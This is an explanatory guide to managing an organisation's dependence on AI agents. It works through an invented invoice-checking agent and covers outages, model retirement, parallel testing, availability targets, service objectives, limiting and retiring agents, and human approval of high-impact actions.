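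If an agent's fallback uses another AI model, the team needs to test with both unavailable, because they can fail at the same time. On 3 September 2026, several AI services failed within about half an hour of each other. International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* describes disruptions to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Cursor, a coding tool that uses models from several suppliers, said Claude and Grok had caused its problems. OpenAI blamed a routing error for its outage and SpaceX blamed a computing centre in Memphis for Grok's, and nobody published a common cause. A team that planned to switch from ChatGPT to Claude in an emergency might have lost both that morning.

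When a supplier retires a model, the withdrawal is permanent. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) estimates from public code on GitHub that 82 per cent of changes away from a retired model came after the shutdown date. The median change came 39 days late. Two people read a sample of the late changes and classed 40 per cent as repairs to live software and 45 per cent as planned changes that mentioned no breakage, so the 82 per cent figure is not the share of applications that broke. The study also could not include applications that broke and that nobody repaired.

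About 8 per cent of the genuine changes in the sample involved a silent failure. One application meant to identify dog breeds had been returning "Golden Retriever" every time.

Long notice before a test probably helps, provided it reaches the right person. In Kim's results, 89 per cent of the changes were late where Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice, compared with 13 per cent where OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, a service for building assistants. But the late share ranged from 59 to 97 per cent for OpenAI models with about six months' notice, and replacing the Assistants API required a rewrite that teams had to plan anyway. Several developers learned of a retirement only from an error message. Kim recommends putting warnings in the service's own replies as well as in emails, and the same reasoning supports putting a notice in the invoice agent's file.

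### Changing the agent instead of removing it

A consumer can survive an outage and still depend on the agent's being right, or on its staying the same.

| Change (invented example) | Dependence it could reveal | Why an outage might miss it |
|---|---|---|
| A new model adds "possible" to every note | A buyer ignores all notes with that word | The buyer would see no notes for a day and think nothing of it |
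| The amounts move to another column | The month-end script reads the fourth column | With yesterday's file still there, the script finishes normally |
| The agent stops making 30 false flags a month | The script still subtracts 30 from the total | The subtraction does no harm until the agent improves |
| An amount has an extra zero | The finance manager has no way to check the total | The manager would use last month's figures |

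Errors in an agent's output can be harder to notice than missing output. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran groups of cooperating agents more than 29,000 times and interfered with many of the messages between them, for example by dropping some and deleting part of others. Among the failed tasks with complete records, 20.7 per cent gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong. When part of a message was missing, the figure was 76.2 per cent. These results suggest that a file with half its rows missing could cause more trouble than a missing file, though the rates depend on the faults the researchers chose and don't predict how often a company's agents would fail silently.

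In one arrangement of the agents, 53 per cent of tasks succeeded despite the faults, compared with about 3 per cent in each of the other two. Zhou and colleagues found that this arrangement did better mainly because its agents had another route to the same information. A consumer of an agent's output is similarly safer with a second source, as long as that source doesn't take its figures from the same agent.

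Engineers can cause such faults with published tools. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes one that disrupts messages between agents, model calls and tool calls, then saves matching traces of the normal and disrupted runs. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) simulates failures to compare how well agents handle them. These tools test only the system an engineer connects to them, so they wouldn't find an analyst's script on an office computer.

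Changing the model can introduce unintended faults. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, asked three successive OpenAI models 900 test questions, 50 times each. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the average score on a hard mathematics test rose by 7.3 percentage points, but the newer model was reliably worse on 6 per cent of the questions. A consumer that needs those answers does not benefit from the higher average.

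Changing the model can also change the format of its output. On an instruction-following test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 under strict marking, but only 0.04 points lower when the marking ignored small formatting differences. A person reading the answers would hardly notice the change, but a script that expects an exact layout might stop working. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found similar changes between Claude models in a small, manual trial. For example, one model wrapped its output in extra data, and another wrote JavaScript when the task called for Python.

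### Running the new version beside the old one

The owner can test a change safely by running the old and new versions on the same invoices and showing consumers only the old version's results. The new version writes to a test folder and shouldn't be able to write in the accounting system, or clerks would find two notes on every invoice.

The owner then compares the two sets of results, starting with the output format. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) recommends replaying recorded cases on every update and treating the output format as a fixed contract, because the format is more likely to break than the reasoning and is easier to check. The tutorial is about industrial control, but its advice applies equally well to invoices.

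Comparing the judgments of two versions takes more than one run of each, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Xu and Wu cite earlier work on smaller models in which asking each question only once missed 42 per cent of the questions whose results had reliably changed. The owner of the invented agent could run 200 old invoices, including some from the supplier that rounds its tax differently, through each version ten times.

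Next, the owner runs copies of the consumers on the new results. If the new version makes no false flags, the copy of the month-end script will give a total that is too low, and the analyst can remove the subtraction before anyone uses the figure. The owner should also put any planted errors in these copies. To test whether the finance manager would spot a wrong total, the owner could agree on an exercise in advance and show the manager several old reports, including one with an altered total.

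Real consumers should switch only after that, starting with one that has agreed to go first. The owner keeps the old version ready in case the switch fails.

This works only while the old model is still available. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes replacing the model in a customer-service system that handles 5.3 million chats a month, with the old model as the benchmark for acceptable quality. The supplier's models needed replacing roughly every 12 months. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the first such change at the software company Tursio took a couple of months, and that a set procedure later cut this to a couple of weeks. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring publicly released models, so a team's first replacement could take the whole notice period.

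A parallel run includes only the consumers the owner knows about. To find others, the owner can publish the old and new files side by side, announce when they will stop publishing the old one, and check the folder's access log for anyone still opening the old file.

### When to leave the agent running

A test outage is unjustified if it could injure someone, cause a missed legal deadline or do irreversible damage. Engineers at Google argue that users of most services can't tell 99.99 per cent availability from 100 per cent, but they make an exception for antilock brakes and pacemakers. The same caution applies to an agent that sorts emergency calls or prepares a tax return due that afternoon. An agent that helps with security incidents should be tested in a drill. In all these cases, a rehearsal or a test on a copy of the system can reveal most of what an outage would.

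An outage that looks harmless can still be unfair. The analyst in the invented example used a file that everyone in the department was allowed to open, and nobody said it might disappear. The outage could also delay payment to a supplier who had no part in using or testing the agent.

The usual reply is that the agent will fail someday anyway. A planned outage happens when the right people are at work, and the owner can end it in minutes. Google's engineers make a similar argument for Chubby's planned outages, which force service owners to deal with the possibility of failure sooner.

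That reply is convincing for an agent that an organisation means to keep for years, but less so for a pilot that may close next month, because the pilot's users might otherwise never have faced a real failure. It also assumes that the people affected can act on what they learn. Chubby's users were mostly engineers who could repair their own software, but a supplier waiting for payment has no way to fix the problem. If the analyst has already said in an interview that the report can't be produced without the file, removing the file just to confirm this would be hard to defend.

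Consent would remove much of the unfairness. Oh and colleagues had approval from their university's ethics board and told participants that they could quit at any time. A company can't get consent from consumers it hasn't found, but it can let the consumers it knows about ask for an exemption. From each request, the owner learns that the person depends on the agent and usually which day they need it.

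## Deciding whether to support, limit or retire the agent

Once an organisation knows who depends on an agent, it can support the agent as a service that others may rely on, limit it to fewer callers and tasks, or retire it. It can also combine these, for instance by supporting one task and dropping another. Until the organisation decides, the agent keeps running, and more people may build on it even though nobody has promised to maintain it.

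### Who has to take part

The agent's owner can't make this decision alone. In the invented example, the head of accounts payable has authority over the invoice agent but not over the payment scheduler, which treasury runs. If payments would go wrong without the agent, someone responsible for payments has to decide whether to accept that risk.

| Decision | Who takes part besides the owner | Evidence in its favour |
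|---|---|---|
| Support | The manager who will pay for it, the managers of the dependent processes, and the security team | Important work needs the agent, its error rate is acceptable, and consumers have no cheaper substitute |
| Limit | The administrator of its accounts, and the manager of any consumer that would lose access | Some callers have no real need, some permissions go unused, or one task is much riskier than the rest |
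| Retire | The managers of all known consumers, the administrator, and whoever must keep the agent's records | Few people would miss it, a tested substitute exists, or its errors cost more than the work it saves |

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wants teams to settle before deployment who owns the agent, approves its access, monitors its behaviour, reviews incidents and can stop it. A team that never expected its pilot to spread may have settled only who owns it.

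*NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the NCSC's interim advice of August 2026 also calls for the ability to halt an agent immediately. If the agent has outside consumers, whoever can halt it needs a current list of people to call, because stopping the agent in the invented example on a Tuesday morning could also stop the payments.

### A decision table

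The choice depends mainly on how much harm a failure would do, how soon the harm would follow, how many processes the failure would affect, and whether people have a working fallback. In the table below, serious harm means a large loss of money, a missed legal deadline or damage to someone outside the organisation. These cut-offs are a starting point, and each organisation should set its own.

| Harm if the agent fails | Time until harm | Processes affected | Fallback | Decision |
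|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | Too short for the fallback to start | Any number | Missing, untested or too slow | Admit no new consumers. Build a fallback, then support the agent, or move the work elsewhere |
| Serious | Long enough for the fallback to start | Any number | Tested | Support |
| Minor | Any | Three or more | Any | Support, with modest targets |
| Minor | Any | One or two | Missing or untested | Limit the agent to these consumers, with no promise of service |
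| Minor | Any | One or two | Tested | Retire, unless the agent saves more than it costs |
| None | – | Any number | Not needed | Cut the consumer off |

An untested fallback belongs in the first row even if harm is weeks away, because nobody knows how long the fallback would take. A manual method that takes four hours is fast enough for a weekly report but too slow for a payment run due in one hour.

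The owner should assess the harm from a missing answer and from a wrong answer separately, then base the decision on whichever is worse. If the hypothetical supplier-rating program received no flags for a month, its ratings would only be out of date, but if it received a false flag, a supplier might lose a contract.

Here is the table applied to the three undeclared callers and the month-end report. The number of processes includes each consumer and the processes that depend on it.

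| Consumer (invented example) | Harm | Time until harm | Processes | Fallback | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment scheduler | Serious: it pays disputed invoices or pays nobody | Minutes, on payment mornings | 3 | Nobody left in the team can make the list | Build a fallback, then support |
| Month-end report | Serious: the company may keep too little cash | Hours, at month-end | 2 | The same missing list | Build a fallback, then support |
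| Supplier-rating program | Serious: a supplier may lose a contract | Weeks | 3 | A buyer could check the flags first, but nobody has tried | Test the check, then support |
| Log-copying script | None | – | 1 | Not needed | Cut off |

Training two clerks to make the list of disputed invoices by hand would give both the scheduler and the report the fallback they need, and is probably the best use of the first week's effort. The harm to the two declared callers, the finance dashboard and the purchasing agent, would be minor, and the owner can keep serving them without promising more.

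Cutting off the script would reduce outside calls from 420 to 180 a week, and their share of all calls from 35 to 19 per cent, but it would not change how much anyone depends on the agent, because nobody reads the script's log.

### How much availability the agent can offer

Before supporting the agent, the owner has to work out how much of the time it will be available. Suppose that it is available 99 per cent of the time, and that a consumer also needs two other services, each available 99.9 per cent of the time. If the three fail independently, the consumer has everything it needs for this share of the year:

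0.99 × 0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 0.988

The remaining 1.2 per cent of a year is about 105 hours. The agent accounts for about 88 of them, so improving the other two services would hardly help.

Assuming independence makes little difference here. The consumer would lose 105 hours if the outages never overlapped, and 88 if the shorter outages always fell within the agent's.

Independence matters much more for a backup. If two models are each available 99 per cent of the time and fail independently, both are down at once for about 53 minutes a year. If a tenth of the first model's downtime coincides with the second's, both are down for nearly nine hours a year.

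Availability of 99 per cent is realistic for an agent that uses a commercial model. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) puts the availability of Anthropic's Claude API, the service through which other programs use its models, at about 99.05 per cent over the 90 days to late April, or roughly 20 hours of disruption. In late August, Anthropic's status page (2026) showed 99.46 per cent over 90 days, or about 12 hours of disruption.

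OpenAI (2026) reported 99.99 per cent availability for its APIs from December 2025 to March 2026. This figure combines all models, customer tiers and error types, and OpenAI notes that individual customers' availability may vary. The two companies' figures also cover different periods, so they can't be used to rank the companies fairly. An agent that can use only one model can't be more available than that model, so an owner whose supplier delivers 99.46 per cent shouldn't promise 99.9 per cent.

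Connectors add outages of their own. According to Anthropic's incident log (2026), a fault at Microsoft broke the email, calendar and search tools in Claude's Microsoft 365 connector for many requests on 12 and 13 November. The fault lasted almost 25 hours, nearly three times the yearly downtime that a 99.9 per cent uptime target allows.

Claude itself had problems during the same period. Some scheduled tasks ran more than two hours late, and others didn't run at all. An agent that wrote a nightly file could have failed to write it that night and been working normally by the time anyone checked.

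### Google's rule of the extra nine

*The Calculus of Service Availability* (Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues, 2017) describes a rule of thumb at Google that each critical dependency of a service should offer one more nine of availability than the service itself. A dependency is critical if its malfunction causes a corresponding malfunction in the service that uses it. A service that aims for 99.9 per cent availability therefore needs critical dependencies that offer 99.99 per cent.

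The rule comes from dividing up the permitted downtime. If a service's owners reserve half of it for their own faults and split the rest equally among the critical dependencies, of which there are typically five to ten, each dependency can have only a tenth to a twentieth of the total. Cutting downtime to a tenth adds one nine to the required availability, for example raising it from 99.9% to 99.99%.

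Treynor and colleagues count each critical dependency once, because its failure brings down the service wherever it sits in the chain. A dependency of a dependency therefore doesn't need two extra nines of availability. The invented stock-reordering process depends on the invoice agent through both the purchasing agent and the rating program, but its owner should count the invoice agent only once.

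By this rule, an agent with 99 per cent availability can support a process that aims for only 90 per cent, which allows more than 36 days of downtime a year. The rule is too strict for some simple consumers, though. If the month-end script has two critical dependencies, the agent and the file server, each can have a quarter of the script's permitted downtime. An agent with 99 per cent availability could then support a target of 96 per cent.

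Yearly availability percentages are also a poor guide for consumers that need the agent only briefly. The payment scheduler runs 104 times a year. If each run has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing because the agent is unavailable, about one run a year will fail on average, and the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁴, or 65 per cent. How much that matters depends on whether the scheduler can try again an hour later.

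When consumers rely on more availability than a service can deliver, its owner can improve the service, reduce the effect of its failures or lower the published availability target. Treynor and colleagues often favour lowering the target, because consumers then know to redesign their systems or expect less. They warn that if the mismatch remains, an outage will eventually force a change.

A consumer also needs a rule, set in advance, for what to do when it gets no answer. A system fails open if it lets an action go ahead when a check is unavailable, and fails closed if it blocks the action. The payment scheduler would fail open by paying every invoice and fail closed by paying none. It could also use the previous day's list for up to 24 hours and then stop, but somebody in treasury has to make that choice.

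### An available agent can still be wrong

Availability figures don't show whether an agent's answers are correct. In spring 2026, users complained for six weeks that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had gotten worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the company traced the complaints to three separate product changes. The underlying model and the API were unaffected.

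Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, quotes Anthropic's explanation of one of the changes. Anthropic meant to clear the agent's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after an hour's break. A bug cleared it at every turn for the rest of the session, so the agent seemed forgetful and repetitive. A monitor that checks only whether an agent replies would not detect a fault like this.

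Even without a fault, an agent may succeed at a task one day and fail at it the next. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on 15 models, running each agent five times on every task. One set of tasks required general research and the other simulated airline customer service. Each task's consistency score was (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. Five successes score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, so consistency has to be considered alongside accuracy.

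Rabanser and colleagues found that consistency was low for all the models they tested. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, while accuracy rose much more. In the customer-service tasks, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, though the latest models broke fewer rules. The study used only 26 customer-service tasks and one software set-up for each kind of task, and suppliers have since released newer models. It is still a good reason to measure an agent's errors directly, especially when the agent handles money.

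It also recommends that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving a pilot into production, and stricter ones for agents that act without review. By that standard, the agent in the invented example needs to be more reliable for the payment scheduler, which acts on the agent's list automatically, than for the clerks, who open each flagged invoice.

### Turning the agent into a supported service

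A supported agent needs an owner with a budget and enough time. The accounts-payable team may resent answering treasury's questions and paying for its use of the agent, and could reasonably stop in a busy month. Managers whose processes depend on the agent can share the cost, or a central technology team can take over the agent while the accounts-payable team still judges its answers.

The owner should then publish service level objectives. For services that process data, Google Cloud's *Data processing services* recommends measuring correctness and freshness rather than availability and response time. The invented agent needs objectives of both kinds because it answers calls and writes a file.

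| Objective (invented example) | Target | What the target allows |
|---|---|---|
| The file is in the folder by 05:00 | 99% of nights | Three or four late files a year |
| The agent answers calls within 30 seconds | 99% of calls each month | About 40 slow or failed calls a month |
| The agent judges invoices correctly | 98% of a quarterly sample of 200 | Four errors in the sample |

The sample should include invoices that the agent didn't flag, because any mismatches it overlooked will be among them. If the agent's true error rate is 2 per cent, most samples will contain between one and eight errors, so one bad quarter is weak evidence of a decline.

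The agent could meet its monthly target for calls even if every call from the payment scheduler failed, because the scheduler makes only eight or nine of the more than 4,000 calls each month. The owner should add a separate objective for having the list ready at six on Tuesdays and Fridays.

*AgentSLA* (Jouneaux and Cabot, 2025) proposes a formal language for such agreements, so that software can check them. The language includes a measure of drift, the average over the latest period minus the average over the period before. This would catch a sudden drop in accuracy but could miss a slow one. If the error rate rose by half a percentage point each quarter, it would be four points higher after two years, but the measured drift would always be small. Comparing each quarter with the first would show the full increase.

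When a Google service has used up its permitted downtime, its engineers stop making changes, except for urgent security fixes and repairs to whatever caused the downtime. An agent's owner can apply the same rule to new connectors and prompts, but it can't stop changes by the supplier, such as those that made Claude Code worse.

The owner also needs to version the output. When the file layout changes, the owner gives the new file a new name and keeps producing the old one until a published date. The version label in each row lets consumers see whether a change in the agent's judgments coincided with an upgrade.

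Notice of a change should be longer than the consumer's work cycle. A week is enough for the payment scheduler, but the analyst needs more than a month to try the new file at a month-end. The model supplier's notice period limits how much notice the team can give. If the supplier gives 60 days' warning before withdrawing a model and the team needs 30 days to test a replacement, the team can give consumers only 30 days' notice.

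Two named people should rehearse the fallback every quarter and record how long it takes. If making the list by hand takes five hours and treasury can delay payments by only three, the fallback has failed even if the list is correct.

### Limiting callers, tasks and permissions

The owner can start limiting an agent by admitting only declared callers. The Australian Signals Directorate's joint guidance recommends keeping a trusted registry of agents and keys and denying access to any that aren't in it. Before enforcing this rule, the owner should spend a few weeks logging the calls it would block and contacting whoever is behind them. An administrator can limit access to the file by moving it from the general finance folder to one that only declared readers can open.

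Declaring a new use should take only a few minutes. If the form takes longer than copying the figures, the next analyst will copy them without declaring the use, and the owner will know less than before about who uses the agent.

Separating unrelated tasks makes each easier to control. The joint guidance recommends separate agents for different functions, with strict controls where one hands work to another. The company could split the invented agent into one that checks invoices and writes the file and another that adds notes to the accounting system. An attacker who took over the first couldn't write to the accounting system, and the company could retire the second without disrupting payments.

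Splitting an agent can reduce availability for a consumer that needs both parts. If each part is available 99 per cent of the time, both are available together only 98 per cent of the time, which doubles the hours lost. The split in the invented example avoids this because no outside consumer needs the notes.

A simpler remedy may be to remove one action from a connector. Clinton recommends taking especially dangerous actions, such as deleting, off an agent's list of tools. In the invented example, the administrator could keep the connector's ability to check whether an invoice has been paid and remove its ability to write notes.

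The administrator can also withdraw the three permissions the agent hasn't used recently, after asking whether any rare jobs need them and moving the agent off the shared service account.

### Retiring the agent

Suppose the invented company buys accounting software that checks invoices itself. It could retire the agent in five steps:

1. **Announce the date.** The owner writes to every known consumer and puts a notice in the file and in the agent's replies. The owner also stops issuing keys and removes the agent from any directory where other agents might find it.
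2. **Migrate the consumers.** Each consumer tries the replacement through a full cycle, which for the analyst includes a month-end. The new software may define a disputed invoice differently, so the analyst compares both totals for the same month.
3. **Withdraw in stages.** The notes go first, then access for one caller at a time, and finally the file.
4. **Stop the agent and revoke its credentials.** The administrator does both, including for any copies of the agent used in testing.
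5. **Check for remaining calls.** The old address refuses every request, tells the caller whom to contact, and logs the attempt.

The fourth step involves both stopping the agent's work and revoking its credentials. OpenAI points out that stopping a task may leave a token working in another service, and that revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way. An administrator who only switches the agent off could leave a usable login behind for months.

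Retiring an agent is harder when it shares an account with other programs. In the invented example, deleting the shared service account would stop those programs too, but leaving it unchanged would let anyone who found the agent's old settings read supplier bank details. The administrator should instead change the account's password or key and give the new one only to the remaining programs.

A retired agent's old address should return an error, which is much safer than an empty answer. If it returned an empty list of disputed invoices, the payment scheduler could treat that as no disputes and pay everyone. The last file the agent put in the shared folder should be removed too.

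The owner should keep logging refused calls for about 13 months, so that yearly jobs show up too. This takes few resources, since the agent itself is no longer running.

### How freely to let agents grow

Security agencies and AI developers give different advice about how far to let an agent grow. In their joint guidance, the six agencies say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They expect agents to behave unexpectedly at times. Until security practices and standards mature, they recommend "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

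Clinton warns that approving agents without controls causes incidents, but also argues that refusing requests for agents leads staff to adopt them secretly, with no monitoring and usually no way to switch them off. OpenAI similarly says that controls which obstruct legitimate work can push people towards less governed tools, though it advises starting with a clearly defined purpose and narrow access. Anthropic's default is to give a small group access, watch the records of what the agent does, and then expand access.

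The companies and the agencies both have interests that bias them, though these don't show who is right. The two companies earn more when customers use more agents. Clinton's article pairs each recommended control with a description of how an Anthropic product provides it, and the page ends with an invitation to contact the sales team. The agencies don't sell agents, but people may blame them for a breach and are unlikely to blame them for work that an agent could have saved.

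Clinton gives no figures to show that refusal leads people to hide their use. Some users switched to other AI tools during the Copilot outage, which offers some support, but those users had suddenly lost an existing tool. The claim is plausible for a popular assistant that anyone can open in a browser, but less so for an agent that needs access to the accounting system, because staff can't easily connect one without an administrator.

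A better argument for offering a quick official route is that, according to Clinton, people avoid security reviews mainly because the approved process is slow. A faster process would remove that reason whether or not the company also restricts risky tasks. At Anthropic, staff without engineering backgrounds built agents for compliance work on an internal platform where the company could see them.

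Watching an agent before expanding it has a serious weakness when the concern is dependence. Clinton assesses an agent by asking what untrusted content it reads, what actions it can take, how much damage it could do and what the company can observe, but not who relies on its output. The invented agent's own records would show no problems month after month while the analyst built a report that depended on its file.

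The agencies' rule has a similar weakness. Checking invoices for six clerks was a low-risk task, but it became high-risk when treasury connected the payment scheduler. The guidance calls for mechanisms to stop agents approved for low-risk work from moving into riskier activities by themselves, but here a person made the change and the agent kept doing the same work. The guidance also recommends human approval for high-impact actions, so the agencies seem to expect some organisations to go beyond low-risk tasks.

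Both sides favour expanding in stages but disagree about where to stop. Clinton's strongest evidence is the incident-response agent, whose unexpected request for a code change did no harm because a person reviewed the change before release. That supports expansion where someone can check or undo the result, but not letting an agent send money or contact customers unchecked, because nobody can reliably reverse those actions. The agencies' caution is more convincing for these actions, particularly given the inconsistency that Rabanser and colleagues measured.

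An organisation could therefore let others use an agent's output fairly freely, provided each new user declares that use and has a working fallback, but be much stricter about what the agent may do without review. In the invented company, more departments could use the list of disputed invoices once two clerks can make it by hand. If someone later proposed letting the agent release payments itself, a person should still approve each one, even after a year without a mistake.
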